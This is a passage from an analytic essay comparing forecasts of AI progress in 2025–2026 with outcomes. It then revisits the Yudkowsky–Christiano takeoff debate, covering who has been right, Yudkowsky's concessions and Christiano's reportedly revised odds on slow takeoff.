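| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
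| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when a company leader expected something in six months, a good guess was that it would take six to eighteen months. AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054.

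The errors went in both directions. Todd's median forecast for the leading developers' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which is probably too high. He and most other forecasters were right that GDP and employment would show no large effect yet. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 benchmarks was fairly good. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and AI got 40.7%. Their big miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

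Some well-known forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks the most prominent public claims about AI, had settled five claims by August 2026, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold had come true on time. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that their own scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. The scenario is still one of the more accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison.

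None of this shows directly whether progress was smooth. A forecaster can be late because progress was faster than expected every year, or because it jumped once. The table gives both cases, starting from the same forecast:

| Years after the forecast | Lead if progress is always 50% faster | Lead after one early jump worth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
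| 3 | 18 months | 12 months |

The error after two years is the same in both cases, so you can't tell them apart from a final score alone. You need to compare the errors at several dates.

Todd's explanation of his mistakes suggests that he mainly misjudged how fast progress would be. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also read benchmark percentages too literally, treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12% rather than one from 10% to 20%. Either mistake would make a forecaster predict advances too late even if progress were perfectly smooth.

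*AI 2027* describes very fast but fairly continuous progress, in which AI gradually takes over its own development. Its relative success suggests that the typical forecaster's mistake was about how fast progress would be.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote under the 2021 transcript that the predictability of machine learning was a crux for him and Yudkowsky, so these errors bear on the deeper argument. He said he would change his mind considerably if somebody forecast it extremely well for years. Ordinarily, though, he counted forecasting scores as only 1–10% of the evidence for judging how well someone reasons about AGI. So far nobody in Todd's comparison has met Bensinger's standard. Forecasters did well on 2025's benchmarks a year ahead, but two-year forecasts have often failed, which fits his view better than the view that a careful person can simply extend the trend lines.

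### Who has come out ahead?

In 2025 people began rereading the old conversations to see who had been right. One commenter's quick verdict was that Christiano looked mildly better, because he had predicted more investment, revenue and impact before AGI, and a smoother improvement in coding. The same commenter credited Yudkowsky with winning the Olympiad bet and noted in passing that Nvidia counted against Christiano, but complained that Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. This verdict seems fair, provided Christiano's advantage is understood to be small.

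Others disagreed about what Yudkowsky had claimed. One of his defenders pointed out that the best language models could barely reason in late 2024 and reached Olympiad gold about eight months later, which looks fast. Critics cited his debate with Hanson, in which he defined "fast" as "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A former MIRI employee remembered the strong claim that AI would take days, weeks or months to go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity. By that standard, progress since 2022 has been slow. But Yudkowsky's strongest claims were about what happens after a threshold, and it is hard to show that any system has crossed it.

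Another 2025 comment argued that AI with gold-medal mathematics and little effect on the economy should surprise Christiano more than Yudkowsky. That is a reasonable reading of the two theories, since Yudkowsky had stressed friction, but Christiano had already allowed for this case. While discussing the bet in 2021, he wrote that Olympiad gold "could be well before massive economic impact", and that it would surprise him only if it came within three years; it came after three years and eight months.

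#### Concessions

Asked about his old comparison between the village idiot and Einstein, Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like the first to seeming like the second. AI made that transition faster in mathematics than Christiano expected, but Yudkowsky now accepts that it took longer than he had thought across intellectual work as a whole.

He hasn't conceded the wider argument. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) complained that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had relied on estimates that put AGI about thirty years away and the chance of ruin near 10%. One reply defended the funder but agreed that its best-known estimate of the time to AGI was too long, mainly because it left out how much AI would speed up its own development. Correcting that timing error makes takeoff look closer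 but not more abrupt.

Another writer on Yudkowsky's side of the debate found the smoothness of recent progress "mildly surprising". The writer thought smoothness before AI takes over its own research had never been the main question, and offered a two-to-one bet that the central predictions of Christiano's 2018 essay would fail.

#### Christiano's changed probability

Christiano may now agree that they probably will. In a 2026 discussion of Yudkowsky's record, a commenter who had spoken to him a few days earlier reported that he put the chance of slow takeoff, as defined by the four-year doubling test, at only 40%. In late 2021 he had given about 30% to a fast takeoff by the same definition, which implies roughly 70% for a slow one. (The true figure was probably a little lower, because he also allowed for there being no takeoff.)

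If the report is accurate, his odds on slow takeoff fell from 7:3 to 2:3, a factor of 3.5. That is a shift of about 1.8 bits against his earlier view, nearly twice what he lost on the Olympiad. But the report is a secondhand remark, and the commenter gave no reasons for the change.

Shorter timelines could explain much of it. If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2030, output would have to grow by an average of 19% a year from 2027 to double in the four years before that. If output grows by 3.4% in 2027, as the IMF expects, growth would have to average about 25% a year over the next three years. Anyone who expects superintelligence that soon should therefore doubt that takeoff will pass the test, even if every measure of AI capability rises smoothly.

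So the 40% doesn't mean Christiano has adopted Yudkowsky's view. In 2021, he gave 30% to a fast takeoff by his own definition, but only 10–20% to the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagined. The rest of the 30% covered cases where AI outran the economy but people still saw it coming. No one has reported how he would divide the remaining 60% today.
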